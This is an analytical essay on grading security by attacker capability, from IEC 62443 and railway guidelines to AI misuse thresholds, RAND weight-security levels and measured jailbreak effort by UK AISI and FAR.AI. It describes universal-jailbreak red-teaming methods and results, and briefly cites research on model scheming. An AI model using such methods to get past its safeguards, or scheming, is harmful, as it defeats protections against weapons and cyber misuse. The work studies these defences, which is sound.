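Protection against floods of network messages is the same from SL-C 2 upwards. In the draft's summary table, only five requirements first appear at SL-C 4: lifetime limits for passwords used by software and devices, approval of certain actions by two people, protection of the time source, records that tie every action to the user or device responsible, and audit records on media that nobody can overwrite. An attacker with "extended" resources and high motivation might be far more dangerous than one with "moderate" resources, but the requirements for a component differ only by these five functions. They are sensible precautions, but it would be surprising if adding them always turned a component that can stop a hacker group into one that can stop a nation state.

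The functions also have to work, and the draft adds a full evaluation method to check this. An evaluator reviews how the supplier developed the component, goes through each requirement and looks at the results of security tests. The tests come in three grades. Grade 1 consists mainly of automated scans without a login, and grade 2 adds logged-in scans. Only grade 3 includes manual attacks by experienced *penetration testers*, who look for ways into a system. Part 4-1, on secure product development, contains the procedure for choosing the grade.

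To pass the manual test, the supplier must correct every vulnerability the testers find or document why it is irrelevant, and no vulnerability may pose more risk than is acceptable for the product's intended surroundings. The testers must document their experience, the range of attacks they covered and the "reasonable duration" of their work. The draft suggests eight hours per interface and protocol as a guideline for automated tests with malformed data, but it gives no figure for the human testers. A buyer therefore can't tell from a pass how many hours of skilled attack the component withstood. The Common Criteria, a separate standard for evaluating IT products, does score the effort an attack requires.

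Meeting a level is still good evidence that a system blocks certain easy attacks. If the intruders got into the Norwegian dam through a weak password, even the SL 1 password requirements might have kept them out. Buyers can also compare products more easily by their functions than by their suppliers' general assurances. CENELEC's *CLC/IEC TS 62443-6-2:2025* (2025) describes a method meant to give repeatable and reproducible results, so different evaluators should reach the same verdict on the same component.

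A flaw in one of the functions is harder to catch. A controller may have multifactor authentication but also a programming error that lets an attacker bypass the login. Until somebody finds the error, the controller meets the requirement, and checking the list more thoroughly would not reveal it. Misuse of the functions by the plant's own staff is another gap, which the series addresses with a separate scale of *maturity levels* that grade how thoroughly an organisation follows its security procedures.

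Under the older definition, a security level is a "measure of confidence" that the system is free from vulnerabilities and works as intended, which seems to be more than a list of functions can show. The CENELEC draft instead defines a level as a "set of security measures that supports a degree of risk reduction", which is closer to what an evaluator can establish.

SL 1 is a partial exception, because it deals mostly with mistakes. Braband compared the 41 requirements for SL 1 in Part 3-3 with existing railway safety standards. The standards directly covered more than half of them, and about another quarter were already usual practice in railway safety systems. The rest mostly concerned denial of service and the ability to trace what users had done. He concludes that any system with a SIL should also meet the SL 1 requirements, but that the two scales do not simply match, so a SIL 3 function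 does not automatically need SL 3.

### The formula that failed the vote

The definitions describe what each level is for but don't specify which level a particular zone needs. An August 2015 draft of Part 3-2 proposed a way to calculate the required level. Braband, an engineer at Siemens, analysed the proposal in both of his papers.

The draft rated the likelihood *L* of a threat from 1 (remote) to 5 (certain), and its impact *I* from 1 (trivial) to 5 (critical). It then multiplied the two to get a risk score:

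*R* = *L* × *I*

The draft treated a score of 4 as tolerable, so it divided *R* by 4 to find by how much the risk had to fall. The target level followed from this:

SL-T = min(4, ⌊*R*/4 − 1/4⌋)

The half-brackets mean rounding down to a whole number, and "min" caps the result at 4. Scores up to 4 give SL 0, 5 to 8 give SL 1, 9 to 12 give SL 2, 13 to 16 give SL 3, and 17 or above give SL 4.

Braband looks at what happens at the last border. A score of 16 gives 16/4 − 1/4 = 3.75, which rounds down to SL 3. A score of 17 gives 17/4 − 1/4 = 4, which is SL 4. Both scores belong to the highest risk category in the draft, so it is hard to see why they should lead to different requirements. (No two whole numbers from 1 to 5 multiply to 17, so the next score that can actually occur after 16 is 20.)

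Multiplying the scores is a more basic problem, because the numbers 1 to 5 are *ordinal*, which means they rank the categories without measuring the distance between them. A critical impact is worse than a major one, but not necessarily 5/4 as bad. The draft could equally have labelled the impacts A to E, and Braband asks what B × C would then mean.

Suppose one threat is critical but unlikely, scoring 5 × 2 = 10, and another is major and likely, scoring 4 × 4 = 16. The formula assigns SL 2 to the critical threat and SL 3 to the major one. If the committee had labelled a critical impact 10 instead of 5, the five categories would still be in the same order and the plant would be the same. But the critical threat would score 20 and get SL 4, while the major one would stay at SL 3. The result depends on an arbitrary choice of labels, so we can't use it to decide which zone needs more protection.

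Even if the ranks stand for real quantities, multiplying them is often the wrong way to combine them. If each step on both scales meant a tenfold increase, for instance, engineers would have to add the ranks to compare risks. A threat with ranks 1 and 4 would then be ten times as serious as one with ranks 2 and 2, although the draft gives both a score of 4. In an example with numerical scales like those in standards, Braband shows that threats with the same score can differ in actual risk by a factor of almost a thousand.

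He also objects that the draft gave no reason for treating 4 as tolerable and produced one number where the rest of the series needs seven. Another objection is that it allowed SL 0, which makes little sense for safety equipment because somebody will eventually press the wrong button. Under the formula, a major accident with a remote likelihood would score 4 × 1 = 4 and require no protection.

The objection most relevant to grading by attacker is that the draft changed the meaning of a level without saying so. Elsewhere in the series, SL 3 refers to an attacker with moderate resources and specialist skills, but in the formula it refers to an amount of risk reduction. The draft did not explain why the need to cut a risk by a factor of 4 should call for protection against that attacker. The formula treats a security level much like a SIL. A SIL does follow from a required risk reduction, but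 its calculation starts from frequencies that engineers can measure or estimate from records.

The draft failed its vote, and the committee had to restart the work. The version of Part 3-2 published in 2020 requires a risk assessment but leaves the method to the plant owner and includes risk matrices only as examples.

Braband suggests keeping risk matrices as a check, since the industry uses them so widely. Engineers could start from a vector such as (1,1,1,1,1,1,1), go through possible attacks and see which ones still pose too much risk. If the problem is with logins and permissions, they raise the first two numbers to 2 and assess all the attacks again. They repeat this until every risk is tolerable, without having to multiply anything.

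### Scoring the attacker on a German railway

The German railway guideline DKE 0831-104, published in 2015, derives the level from the attacker instead. Braband describes its procedure. Engineers first decide whether a zone or conduit is exposed to malicious attacks at all. If it isn't, SL 1 is enough. Otherwise, they score the resources and know-how of a realistic attacker from 2 to 4 and look up a *preliminary level*:

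| | Low resources (2) | Medium resources (3) | Extended resources (4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common know-how (2) | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| System-specific know-how (3) | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Extended know-how (4) | 3 | 4 | 4 |

The table is not quite symmetrical. An attacker with extended resources and common know-how leads to level 4, but one with extended know-how and low resources leads only to level 3, because someone with enough money can hire the experts they need.

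The guideline then lowers the level by one if the attacker has to be on site, if investigators could trace and identify the attacker, or if the attack would have little or no effect on safety. The reduction is still one if several of these conditions apply.

In an invented example, a trackside cabinet controls a level crossing and has no remote connection. The engineers consider two attackers. A vandal has low resources and common know-how, which gives a preliminary level of 2. A dismissed signalling technician has low resources but extended know-how, which gives 3. The guideline uses the higher result. An attacker would have to open the cabinet, and a camera would probably identify them, so two of the three circumstances apply. The third does not, because trains could hit cars. The final level is 3 − max(1, 1, 0) = 2.

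The level then has to become a vector. Braband argues that confidentiality and availability have little bearing on railway safety, so they stay at SL 1, and that there is no good reason to distinguish between the other five requirements. The cabinet's target is therefore (2,2,2,1,2,2,1). Railway signalling then has only four possible vectors instead of tens of thousands, which is much easier to work with but loses most of the detail the seven numbers were meant to provide.

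Now suppose the railway adds an internet connection for remote maintenance, and someone could use it without being traced. Neither reduction now applies, so protecting against the same technician requires SL 3. If the connection also exposes the cabinet to a group with extended resources, the preliminary and final levels both rise to 4. The required level rises even though the equipment's failure rate and the damage from a collision haven't changed.

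This procedure also uses numbers, but more carefully than the failed formula did, because taking the higher of two levels and moving down by one level both make sense on an ordinal scale. The guideline's table entries and its limit of one reduction are still judgements, and a different committee might have chosen others.

The guideline also leaves motivation out of the scoring. Braband explains that motivation depends on where an attack can take place and whether it can be traced, so the possible reductions already cover it. This reasoning may work for a vandal who fears arrest, but it seems less convincing for a foreign government, whose agents might not care about being identified later. Braband concedes that critics could find the approach too focused on the attacker's capability and not enough on the different ways an attack could unfold, so he adds the check with a risk matrix.

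### Should the level follow the consequences instead?

Some engineers prefer to base the level on the damage an attack could do, because an operator usually knows roughly what would happen if a valve failed to close but may not know who would want to keep it open. PERA's *What are Cyber Security Levels (SLs)*, an online engineering guide, objects that attacker-based definitions make it difficult to compare a cyber risk with the other risks a company might spend money on. It says that many corporations define the levels by consequences instead, with SL 1 for an attack that causes at most a mild inconvenience, such as a nuisance alarm.

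The usual reply is that the standards already take consequences into account, but at a different stage. According to a second ISAGCA paper, the risk assessment considers the consequences and likelihood of an attack to decide which risks to reduce and what measures this requires. The consequences thus help to set the target, and the attacker type describes the protection needed to meet it. A designer who knows only that an explosion would kill twenty people can't tell whether the login needs a second factor in addition to a password, because that depends on whether an attacker could get past the password.

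This reply seems right, because a company could use a scale based only on consequences to decide how much to care about a zone, but not what to build there. But the assessment still needs a likelihood, so the uncertainty about who will attack remains. In Schneider Electric's example matrix, a critical impact gets SL 1 if an attack is remote, SL 2 if it is unlikely, SL 3 if it is possible, and SL 4 if it is likely or certain. Two operators with identical plants and consequences could end up at opposite ends of the scale because one of them finds a deliberate attack hard to imagine.

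Braband doubts that anyone can estimate such likelihoods well enough for a safety decision. Targeted attacks don't happen at random, and past statistics may lose their value as soon as someone discloses a new vulnerability. The German guideline partly avoids this problem by requiring the railway operator and the safety authority to decide together what kinds of attacker are realistic, based on capability rather than frequency. They may well get it wrong, but they have to state which attackers the system should withstand, so others can challenge the choice when a more capable attacker appears.

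## Do AI developers and governments already set misuse thresholds by attacker?

Like the railway operators who follow the German guideline, AI developers describe people in their misuse thresholds. Often, though, they describe the people a model might help and give less detail about who might break its safeguards.

### The person helped and the attacker to withstand

Suppose a chemistry student asks a model how to make a nerve agent, and the model refuses. The student knows nothing about jailbreaks but finds one online that a professional hacker spent several weeks developing, and uses it to get the instructions. The person the model helped is then not the person who defeated its safeguards.

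A misuse threshold can describe the *person helped* (the student), the *attacker to withstand* (the hacker), both or neither. Here are four invented requirements:

| | Attacker to withstand specified | Attacker to withstand left open |
|---|---|---|
| Person helped specified | If a model could help a chemistry student make a nerve agent, its safeguards must hold out against ten security experts for a month. | If a model could help a chemistry student make a nerve agent, it needs strong safeguards. |
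| Person helped left open | The safeguards must hold out against ten security experts for a month. | The model may answer at most 1 in 10,000 harmful requests. |

A developer needs to know both which models require strong safeguards and which attackers those safeguards must stop. Without a defined attacker, such as the ten experts, the developer can't test whether the safeguards are strong enough. IEC 62443 defines attackers, but its definitions don't determine which systems need protection from them, so the plant's risk assessment has to decide that. A SIL doesn't describe an attacker at all.

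One person could fill both roles if the student found a jailbreak without the hacker. But a developer who assumes this will test the safeguards against students and may be unprepared for what the hacker can do.

### Anthropic's weapons thresholds

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is the company's voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks from its models. Version 3.4, which took effect on 8 July 2026, has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. *CB Threat Models*, a summary of an Anthropic model card, calls them CB-1 and CB-2.

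A model crosses Anthropic's CB-1 threshold if it can "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" to make and use weapons that could cause catastrophic damage. Anthropic gives an undergraduate degree in science or engineering as an example of a basic technical background.

CB-2 covers novel weapons with consequences at least comparable to those of COVID-19. It considers how much a model helps a "well-resourced team", for example one with millions of dollars and support from recent PhDs from leading programmes. A model crosses the threshold if the team could use it to design and deploy such a weapon, but would have had to recruit one of a few hundred world-leading specialists if it had only the best AI models of 2023. Fixing the year is sensible because comparing each new model with those already on the market would make it look less dangerous.

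Anthropic describes the attacker separately, and it distinguishes what it recommends for the whole industry from what it plans to do itself. The table also includes Anthropic's threshold for automated research. A model crosses this threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research staff at competitive cost, or if the pace of AI progress doubles for reasons that probably include such automation.

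| Threshold | Person helped | Attacker to withstand, as recommended for the industry | Anthropic's own plan includes |
|---|---|---|---|
| CB-1 | People with a basic technical background | Individual users and relatively small teams | Classifiers at least as robust as its first "Constitutional Classifiers" |
| CB-2 | A well-resourced team without a world-leading specialist | Well-resourced and well-staffed threat actors | Protections at least as strong as for CB-1, covering more uses |
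| Automated research | Left open | Users backed by leading states, and malicious employees | In-house testers who find jailbreaks better than the participants in its bug bounties |

The recommendation for CB-1 is that developers make a strong argument that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic expects this to require safeguards that are difficult to "reliably, sustainably circumvent via jailbreaking". Safeguards might therefore be adequate even if a single harmful answer gets through, but not if a jailbreak keeps working against them.

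This wording covers the student with the hacker's jailbreak, because the jailbreak makes the student more dangerous no matter who found it. But it doesn't specify how much skill, time or money the attacker has whom the model must resist. So two testers could hire very different people to attack the same model, and both could reasonably claim to have checked the recommendation.

The recommended attacker is more capable for CB-2 than for CB-1, but Anthropic doesn't clearly commit to stronger protections for CB-2. It promises protections "at least as strong" as those for CB-1, which allows stronger ones but doesn't require them.

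Anthropic says openly that it can't commit to the industry recommendations unilaterally, because if careful developers paused while others carried on, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. It does promise to delay development if necessary when it has, or will soon have, a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor is close behind. Otherwise, the well-resourced attacker in the CB-2 row is part of a recommendation that Anthropic hopes the industry will adopt.

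Anthropic's plan for automated research comes closest to a test against real people. Anthropic wants its own testers to outperform all the participants in its established bug bounty programmes combined, where outsiders are paid for reporting jailbreaks. This goal is more concrete than a promise of robust classifiers, but the participants' ability depends on who takes part and how much Anthropic pays, so the same result could indicate a different level of skill a year later.

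Anthropic has also repeatedly changed its description of the attacker a model might help. In March 2025, according to its change log, it added a threshold for models that could substantially help "moderately resourced state programs". A later version of the CB-2 threshold, quoted in *CB Threat Models*, referred to "moderately resourced expert-backed teams" and to damage "far beyond" that of COVID-19. Version 3.3 revised the threshold in May 2026. *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, an entry in ConductAtlas' online tracker of companies' terms, reports that Anthropic considers the revision a clarification.

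The change looks larger than that when the July text is compared with the older wording. The weapon no longer has to be far worse than COVID-19, which makes the threshold easier to cross. But the model now has to substitute for a world-leading specialist, which makes it harder to cross, because significant help used to be enough. Readers comparing Anthropic's risk assessments from before and after May 2026 should check which wording each one used.

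### Capability thresholds elsewhere

Most large developers base their thresholds on what a model can do. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, compares the policies of twelve companies, including OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework. One common element is the *capability threshold*, the point at which a specific capability would pose severe risk and require new protections. METR lists model weight security and deployment safeguards as separate elements.

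A developer can satisfy this general definition without describing an attacker. It does have a reason to describe the person a capability would help, because it must consider who might use the capability, and for what, to decide whether the risk is severe. The attacker matters only when the developer chooses the new protections, and a policy can postpone that choice or leave it to the company's judgement.

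The Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory and Concordia AI include the source of a threat in their analysis from the start. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Shanghai AI Lab, 2025) describes each risk by the environment in which people use the model, the "threat source" and the capability that makes the harm possible. The laboratory uses combinations of the three to derive *yellow lines*, which are early warnings based on concrete threat scenarios, and *red lines*, which are outcomes it considers intolerable.

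The threat source could be the person the model helps or the attacker to defend against. It could also be no person at all, because the seven risk areas include deception and self-replication by the model. The term therefore doesn't show which box of the two-way table a threshold belongs in. A model in the yellow zone needs "strengthened mitigations and controlled deployment", but this definition doesn't specify whom the mitigations should stop.

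The laboratory's tests for biological and chemical risk also concentrate on the model. They measure how well it finds errors in laboratory protocols, how much hazardous knowledge it has and how often it refuses inappropriate requests for it. None of the 18 models in the study crossed a red line, but the laboratory could not rule out that most were in the yellow zone for these risks. The refusal test measures how often a model fails on a chosen set of requests, so it doesn't show how long a determined attacker would take to get past the model's refusals.

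### RAND's five levels for protecting weights

The closest AI counterpart to IEC 62443 comes from RAND, an American research organisation, and deals with the theft of *model weights*, the numbers a model learns in training. Someone who steals the weights can run the model on their own computers, where the developer can't apply classifiers, monitor activity or close an account. The developer's refusal safeguards then offer little protection, even if they work well on the official service.

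RAND (2024), in *Securing AI Model Weights*, defines five security levels, called RAND SL1 to RAND SL5 here to distinguish them from the IEC levels. Each level should stop one of five classes of attacker. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, reproduce the definitions of these classes:

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Roughly equivalent to | Time | Budget up to |
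|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAND SL1 | Amateurs | One person with limited professional security expertise | Several days | $1,000 |
| RAND SL2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | One broadly capable security professional | Several weeks | $10,000 |
| RAND SL3 | Crime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced security professionals, or an insider with fewer resources but more access | Several months | $1 million |
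| RAND SL4 | Leading state-sponsored groups in standard operations | 100 experienced people from several professions | A year | $10 million |
| RAND SL5 | The most capable states in their top-priority operations | 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge | Years | $1 billion |

RAND's figures are more specific than the "moderate" and "extended" resources of IEC 62443. Two engineers using them could still disagree about whether a particular group will attack, but they would have roughly the same group in mind. The figures need some care because, as RAND points out, a state can reuse tools and access it has already paid for, so an extra operation may cost it much less than it would cost a newcomer.

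To work out what each level requires, RAND's researchers collected 38 ways of stealing weights, from guessing passwords to an armed break-in. They asked experts to rate, from 1 to 5, how feasible each method would be for each class of attacker. Defences against a method generally start at the lowest level whose attackers scored above 1 for that method. Eight methods are probably out of reach for the three weaker classes but feasible for at least one of the two strongest, so a company could defend well against criminals and still have no protection against these eight.

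RAND's requirements grow much more between levels than those in IEC 62443, where the top level for a component adds only five functions. RAND SL3 calls for two independent layers of security, RAND SL4 for four and RAND SL5 for eight. RAND SL3 also requires a well-funded external team to attack the system with access to its design and code, and at RAND SL4 the testers need experience with intelligence agencies. RAND considered RAND SL5 impossible to achieve in 2024 and expected companies to need help from the national security community to reach it.

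Some of the requirements come from governments. RAND SL3 includes NIST SP 800-171, an American standard for protecting sensitive information, and RAND SL5 includes protection equivalent to that for Top Secret material. Governments have long graded how carefully organisations must guard secrets, and these rules apply fairly easily to model weights, but they are much less useful for deciding which questions a model should refuse.

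The lists also might not stop the attackers they are meant for. RAND's experts largely agreed about the two lowest levels but disagreed about the highest. Some thought the RAND SL3 measures would be enough against anyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a state's top-priority operation. RAND presents its lists as guidance, not a compliance standard. Implementing everything on the RAND SL4 list is good evidence of a company's effort, but weaker evidence that a state could not steal its weights.

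The definitions also describe a system that can "likely" stop its attackers, without giving a probability. The probability matters because the states in the RAND SL4 class can carry out such operations more than 100 times a year. If a system has a 95% chance of stopping each of ten independent operations, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. An attacker-graded level therefore still depends on some assumption about the number of attempts, although the assumption enters in a different place than it does for a SIL.

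### What RAND's scale leaves out

RAND explicitly excludes the misuse of legitimate access. RAND SL4 does not cover a person who opens a paid account and jailbreaks the model, because that person has not stolen anything. The lists do include some familiar safeguards, such as training the model on adversarial prompts and detecting them as they arrive. RAND includes these because an attacker might use prompts to run code on the developer's machines or to copy the model through its answers.

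In the two-way table, RAND's scale specifies the attacker to withstand but not the person the model helps, so Anthropic can combine it with CB-2. Anthropic's recommendation for CB-2 is that protection against theft would probably have to be roughly in line with RAND SL4, which corresponds to an attack by about 100 people working for a year. The same recommendation is less precise about the attacker for jailbreaks, referring only to "well-resourced and -staffed threat actors".

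Even Anthropic's precise security requirement depends on politics. Anthropic would set it according to the strongest plausible attackers outside a credible system of industry safety rules. Actors inside that system would not have to treat each other as threats to their model weights. If a rival state joined, the required level could fall even if the model and the harm it could do stayed the same.

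Brass-Gershovich and colleagues also apply the five attacker classes to *algorithmic insights*, the techniques and know-how behind a model, and give these a separate set of five levels. A company might choose level 4 for its weights and level 2 for its insights, much as an IEC vector sets different levels for different functions. The requirements differ because insights also leak through conversations, conference talks and visible screens, which server security can't prevent.

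A third set of levels, for misuse safeguards, could start from the same attacker classes, but they would fit less well. RAND mostly ranks attackers by their ability to break into computer systems. A patient person who is good at rewording questions may lack that ability, and a biologist may know which harmless-looking questions add up to a dangerous answer. The money and time in the table might carry over, but somebody would have to redefine the skills. Tests of current safeguards give some idea of how much effort people need to get past them.

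### Are AI safety levels a counterpart of SILs?

Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) are researchers in York who study *safety cases*, which are structured arguments that a system is acceptably safe for a given use. In a short passage of *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, they make a different comparison, suggesting that Anthropic's AI Safety Levels (ASLs), which specify sets of safeguards, and Google DeepMind's critical capability levels are potential analogues of SILs.

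SILs and Anthropic's policy follow a similar procedure, in which greater danger leads to stricter requirements. Plant engineers assess a risk, derive a target SIL and build a function that meets it. Anthropic describes its original 2023 policy as a set of "if-then" commitments that applied if a model exceeded certain capabilities. Under a later version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, the company could deploy a model that had crossed a threshold once it had put the ASL-3 safeguards in place and confirmed that the model needed nothing stronger.

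Feakins and colleagues note that industry standards usually underpin SILs, whereas AI levels rest on voluntary commitments, and they don't claim that the two are already equivalent. They would like to see standards for individual hazards. The car industry's ISO 26262, which defines SILs for vehicles, is a model for this. They also mention long-standing reservations about SILs and expect many quantitative methods to work poorly for AI.

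ASLs are more like SILs than critical capability levels are, because ASLs and SILs both grade the protection. A critical capability level indicates how dangerous the model could be if nothing stopped it. In the reactor example, it is more like the 0.1 explosions a year that the company would have had without the safety function. The company derived SIL 2 from this figure and from what it could tolerate.

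But an ASL doesn't specify a probability of failure. The paper does give one numerical example of AI risk reduction. OpenAI and Apollo Research, a company that tests models for deception, reported that a training method cut *scheming*, in which a model secretly pursues its own goals, from over 10% to under 1%. That is a more than tenfold reduction, which is also what a SIL 1 function has to provide. For a misuse safeguard, though, the size of the reduction would depend on who wrote the prompts.

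A more serious difficulty is that ASLs already involve attackers. RAND observed in 2024 that developers' levels are "often defined by which threat actors the model should be secured against". In May 2025, for example, Anthropic narrowed its ASL-3 security standard, according to its change log. The standard had covered all insiders except highly sophisticated ones working for a state. After the change, it also left out all other sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised insiders. RAND SL3, by contrast, is meant to stop insiders, including a senior member of the research team.

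This change weakened the requirement, which did not specify a failure rate. A SIL could not have recorded the change. Anyone who knows the attacker scale can immediately see what Anthropic gave up and argue about whether the exclusion was reasonable. In this respect, ASL-3 security is much closer to an IEC security level than to a SIL.

Feakins and colleagues point out that engineers have traditionally kept safety cases and security cases apart, and they doubt that the two combine easily. Their worked example nevertheless treats a model's ability to help with weapons as a hazardous event, alongside deceptive behaviour by the model. That is reasonable for working out what could go wrong, but it doesn't follow that a SIL is the right grade for the safeguards, because people who want a weapon will look for the requests on which the safeguards fail.

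ASLs have also become less central since Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026. The company still uses the name ASL-3 for a set of protections, but it now recommends that developers across the industry make strong arguments that their models are safe. These arguments are more like the safety cases that Feakins and colleagues favour than like levels. One drawback, which Anthropic admits, is that developers may have very different ideas of a good risk assessment.

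At present, Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether the company's own assessment is adequate. Anthropic thinks it would be better for third parties to judge such assessments for all the leading developers, perhaps under national regulation with similar standards of evidence in different countries. Feakins and colleagues note that frontier AI developers can't yet derive safety requirements from well-established regulations and standards the way other industries can. A third party that wanted to check the CB-2 recommendation would first have to decide how many people should try to jailbreak the model, with what skills and for how long, because Anthropic points to such figures only for theft.

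## How much attacker effort do current AI safeguards withstand?

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests AI models, has its experts try to jailbreak new systems and has published how long some attempts took. FAR.AI has estimated what a jailbreak costs in dollars. Both the time and the cost depend heavily on who is looking for the jailbreak. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released in July 2026, withstood all 1,500 of FAR.AI's attacks, but UK AISI's experts got past its safeguards in every round of their testing.

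### From ten minutes to seven hours

UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares two leading systems released six months apart, between 2024 and 2025. An expert needed 10 minutes to jailbreak the earlier system and more than 7 hours for the later one, about 40 times as long. Both tests were about biological misuse, and a jailbreak counted only if it worked across many requests that the developer had trained the model to refuse.

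UK AISI does not name the systems or describe the access its testers had. Access could make a large difference, because the institute's testers sometimes see much more than customers do. When they looked for jailbreaks in OpenAI's biological safeguards in 2025, OpenAI gave them its internal policy on biological misuse and let them read the reasoning of the models that monitor conversations. OpenAI also switched off some protections so they could test others separately.

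The two times also cover partly different work. The 7 hours went into developing a new jailbreak. The expert who took 10 minutes found and applied a vulnerability that was already public, so that time excludes the effort of originally discovering it.

A single time per system is also weak evidence, because how long a search takes depends partly on luck. Suppose the two systems were equally hard to break, and an expert always had the same chance of finding a jailbreak in the next minute. The search on the later system would still take at least 42 times as long as the search on the earlier one (7 hours against 10 minutes) in about 1 case in 43. That is unlikely enough to suggest a real difference, but the true ratio could easily be 10 or 100 instead of 42.

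If the difference is real, UK AISI's explanation is that several companies had in the meantime added layers of protection, such as better refusal training and real-time conversation monitors, and had put more work into finding and fixing universal jailbreaks. UK AISI expects a novice to take far longer than 7 hours to develop a similar attack.

The progress is uneven, though. UK AISI has found a universal jailbreak in every system it has tested, and some recent systems can still be broken with basic jailbreaks that anyone can find. Attackers can often get answers much more easily to requests outside biology, even from the same model. Models whose weights anyone can download are especially hard to protect, because users can cheaply remove even the refusals trained into them.

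More capable models are not reliably harder to break. UK AISI compared models' scores on a test of scientific knowledge with how well they resisted attacks from a public competition. Differences in capability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in robustness. The institute thinks the strength of safeguards depends mostly on how much effort the developer puts into them.

### UK AISI's attacks on GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol

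The results for named models concern hacking rather than biology, and come from OpenAI's *system cards*, the safety reports it publishes with its models. In the card for GPT-5.5, OpenAI reports that UK AISI developed a universal jailbreak against the model's cyber safeguards in six hours of expert work. The jailbreak succeeded on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied, including in tasks where the model takes many steps. OpenAI does not say how many experts took part, so the six hours could be one person's working time or a team's.

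OpenAI then updated the safeguards several times. UK AISI could not check the final version because the one it received had a configuration problem. OpenAI also hired outside *red teams*, people who attack a system to find its weaknesses. The final version blocked every serious cyber jailbreak that these teams had found and OpenAI had verified. This is good evidence that OpenAI fixed the known problems, but it doesn't show how long the next jailbreak would take to find.

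UK AISI tested GPT-5.6 Sol in several rounds, and OpenAI improved the safeguards after each set of findings. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes the access as "grey box", meaning the testers could see part of the system's inner workings. They had the exact wording of the policy, the reasoning of the model that decides what to block, and immediate feedback on how the classifiers had labelled each message, none of which real attackers would have.

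The experts found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round, often within hours. Some let the model carry out long tasks, such as finding vulnerabilities and developing ways to exploit them, and the jailbroken model seemed to perform as well as usual on public hacking benchmarks. By the launch on 9 July 2026, OpenAI had worked to reproduce and block these jailbreaks. UK AISI expects further testing to uncover similar ones.

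An equally skilled outsider would probably need longer than UK AISI did, because they would have to guess what the testers could read. But an outsider may have months to work and doesn't have to report the jailbreak to OpenAI.

OpenAI concentrates on universal jailbreaks because a serious cyberattack would take the model dozens or hundreds of steps. If each step needed a separate jailbreak, OpenAI argues, the attacker's effort would grow exponentially with the number of steps. That depends on the attacker being unable to repeat a failed step. Suppose an attack needs 20 steps, each with a 50% chance of success. An attacker who has to start again after any failure would complete the attack about once in a million tries, but one who can repeat only the failed step would need about 40 attempts at individual steps on average. The argument is therefore much stronger if OpenAI also detects the failed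 attempts and closes the account.

### FAR.AI's 1,500 attacks

In July 2026, FAR.AI ran the same attacks against four models: Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and xAI's Grok 4.5 (Timm, Struppek et al., *AI Security Leaderboard*, 2026). The team collected 67 jailbreaking techniques, mostly adapted from public sources, which can be combined in more than 100 million ways. A program picked 1,000 of these combinations at random, and one experienced red-teamer put together another 500 using techniques that tend to work in practice.

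The harmful requests covered five domains: biological, chemical, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber. There were 72 requests in each domain. Trying every combination on every request to every model would have taken more than two million prompts, so FAR.AI tested them in three stages:

1. It tried each combination on 8 requests per domain and kept those that worked on at least half.
2. It tried the survivors on 24 other requests in that domain and again kept those that worked on at least half.
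3. It tried the remaining combinations on all 72 requests and counted a combination as a universal jailbreak if it succeeded on at least 75%.

A combination counted if it reached 75% in at least one domain. The first stage screens out few effective attacks, since a combination with a true success rate of 75% has a 97% chance of passing it, compared with 11% for one with a true success rate of 25%.

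AI judges decided whether each answer complied with the request, was relevant to it and contained enough of the harmful content. FAR.AI's staff checked 600 answers and found that the judges had missed 23.6% of the real jailbreaks and wrongly flagged 2.3% of the harmless or useless answers. The counts for the weaker models are therefore probably too low. FAR.AI did not test whether the answers were correct, so its results measure how often the safeguards failed but not how much uplift the answers would give an attacker.

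| Model | Universal jailbreaks from 1,000 random combinations | Average cost of finding one at random | Universal jailbreaks from 500 expert combinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 (6.3%) | about $58 | 385 (77%) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 (1.8%) | about $278 | 231 (46%) |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | none found | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | none found | 0 |

When the expert chose the attacks, a combination of them was 12 times as likely to succeed against Grok 4.5 and 26 times as likely against Gemini 3.1 Pro. The models and requests were the same, so the difference comes entirely from who chose the attacks.

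The expert mostly exploited the same weaknesses as the random search, but more successfully. Across the ten pairings of a weak model with a domain, the two methods' success rates had a rank correlation of 0.93, where 1 would mean the same order. The expert had to spread the attacks evenly over 23 basic strategies and did not tailor them to any one model. An attacker who concentrated on the strategies that work best against Grok 4.5 would probably achieve a success rate above 77%.

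Even the two weak models resisted random search in biology. Ten of the expert's combinations were universal in biology against the older Grok 4.3, but none were against Grok 4.5. In the other four domains, Grok 4.5 was about as easy to jailbreak as Grok 4.3, or easier. This fits UK AISI's finding that developers defend biology best. A single grade for Grok 4.5 would hide this important difference between biology and the other domains.

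FAR.AI also gave each model the 360 requests without a jailbreak, ten times each, to imitate a user who repeats the question. Grok 4.5 gave real help at least once with 15 of them, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol with 1 each, and Claude Fable 5 with none. Although Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol tied on these plain requests, the jailbreak tests found 249 universal jailbreaks for Gemini 3.1 Pro and none for GPT-5.6 Sol.

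The two strong models seem to rely on different layers of protection. Claude Fable 5's service blocked every plain request before the model could answer. GPT-5.6 Sol's service blocked most plain requests about biology and hacking but very few about chemistry or explosives, which the model mostly refused itself. An attacker who got past the filter might face different obstacles in the two systems, and FAR.AI's zeros don't show how large those obstacles would be.

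### What the dollar figures mean

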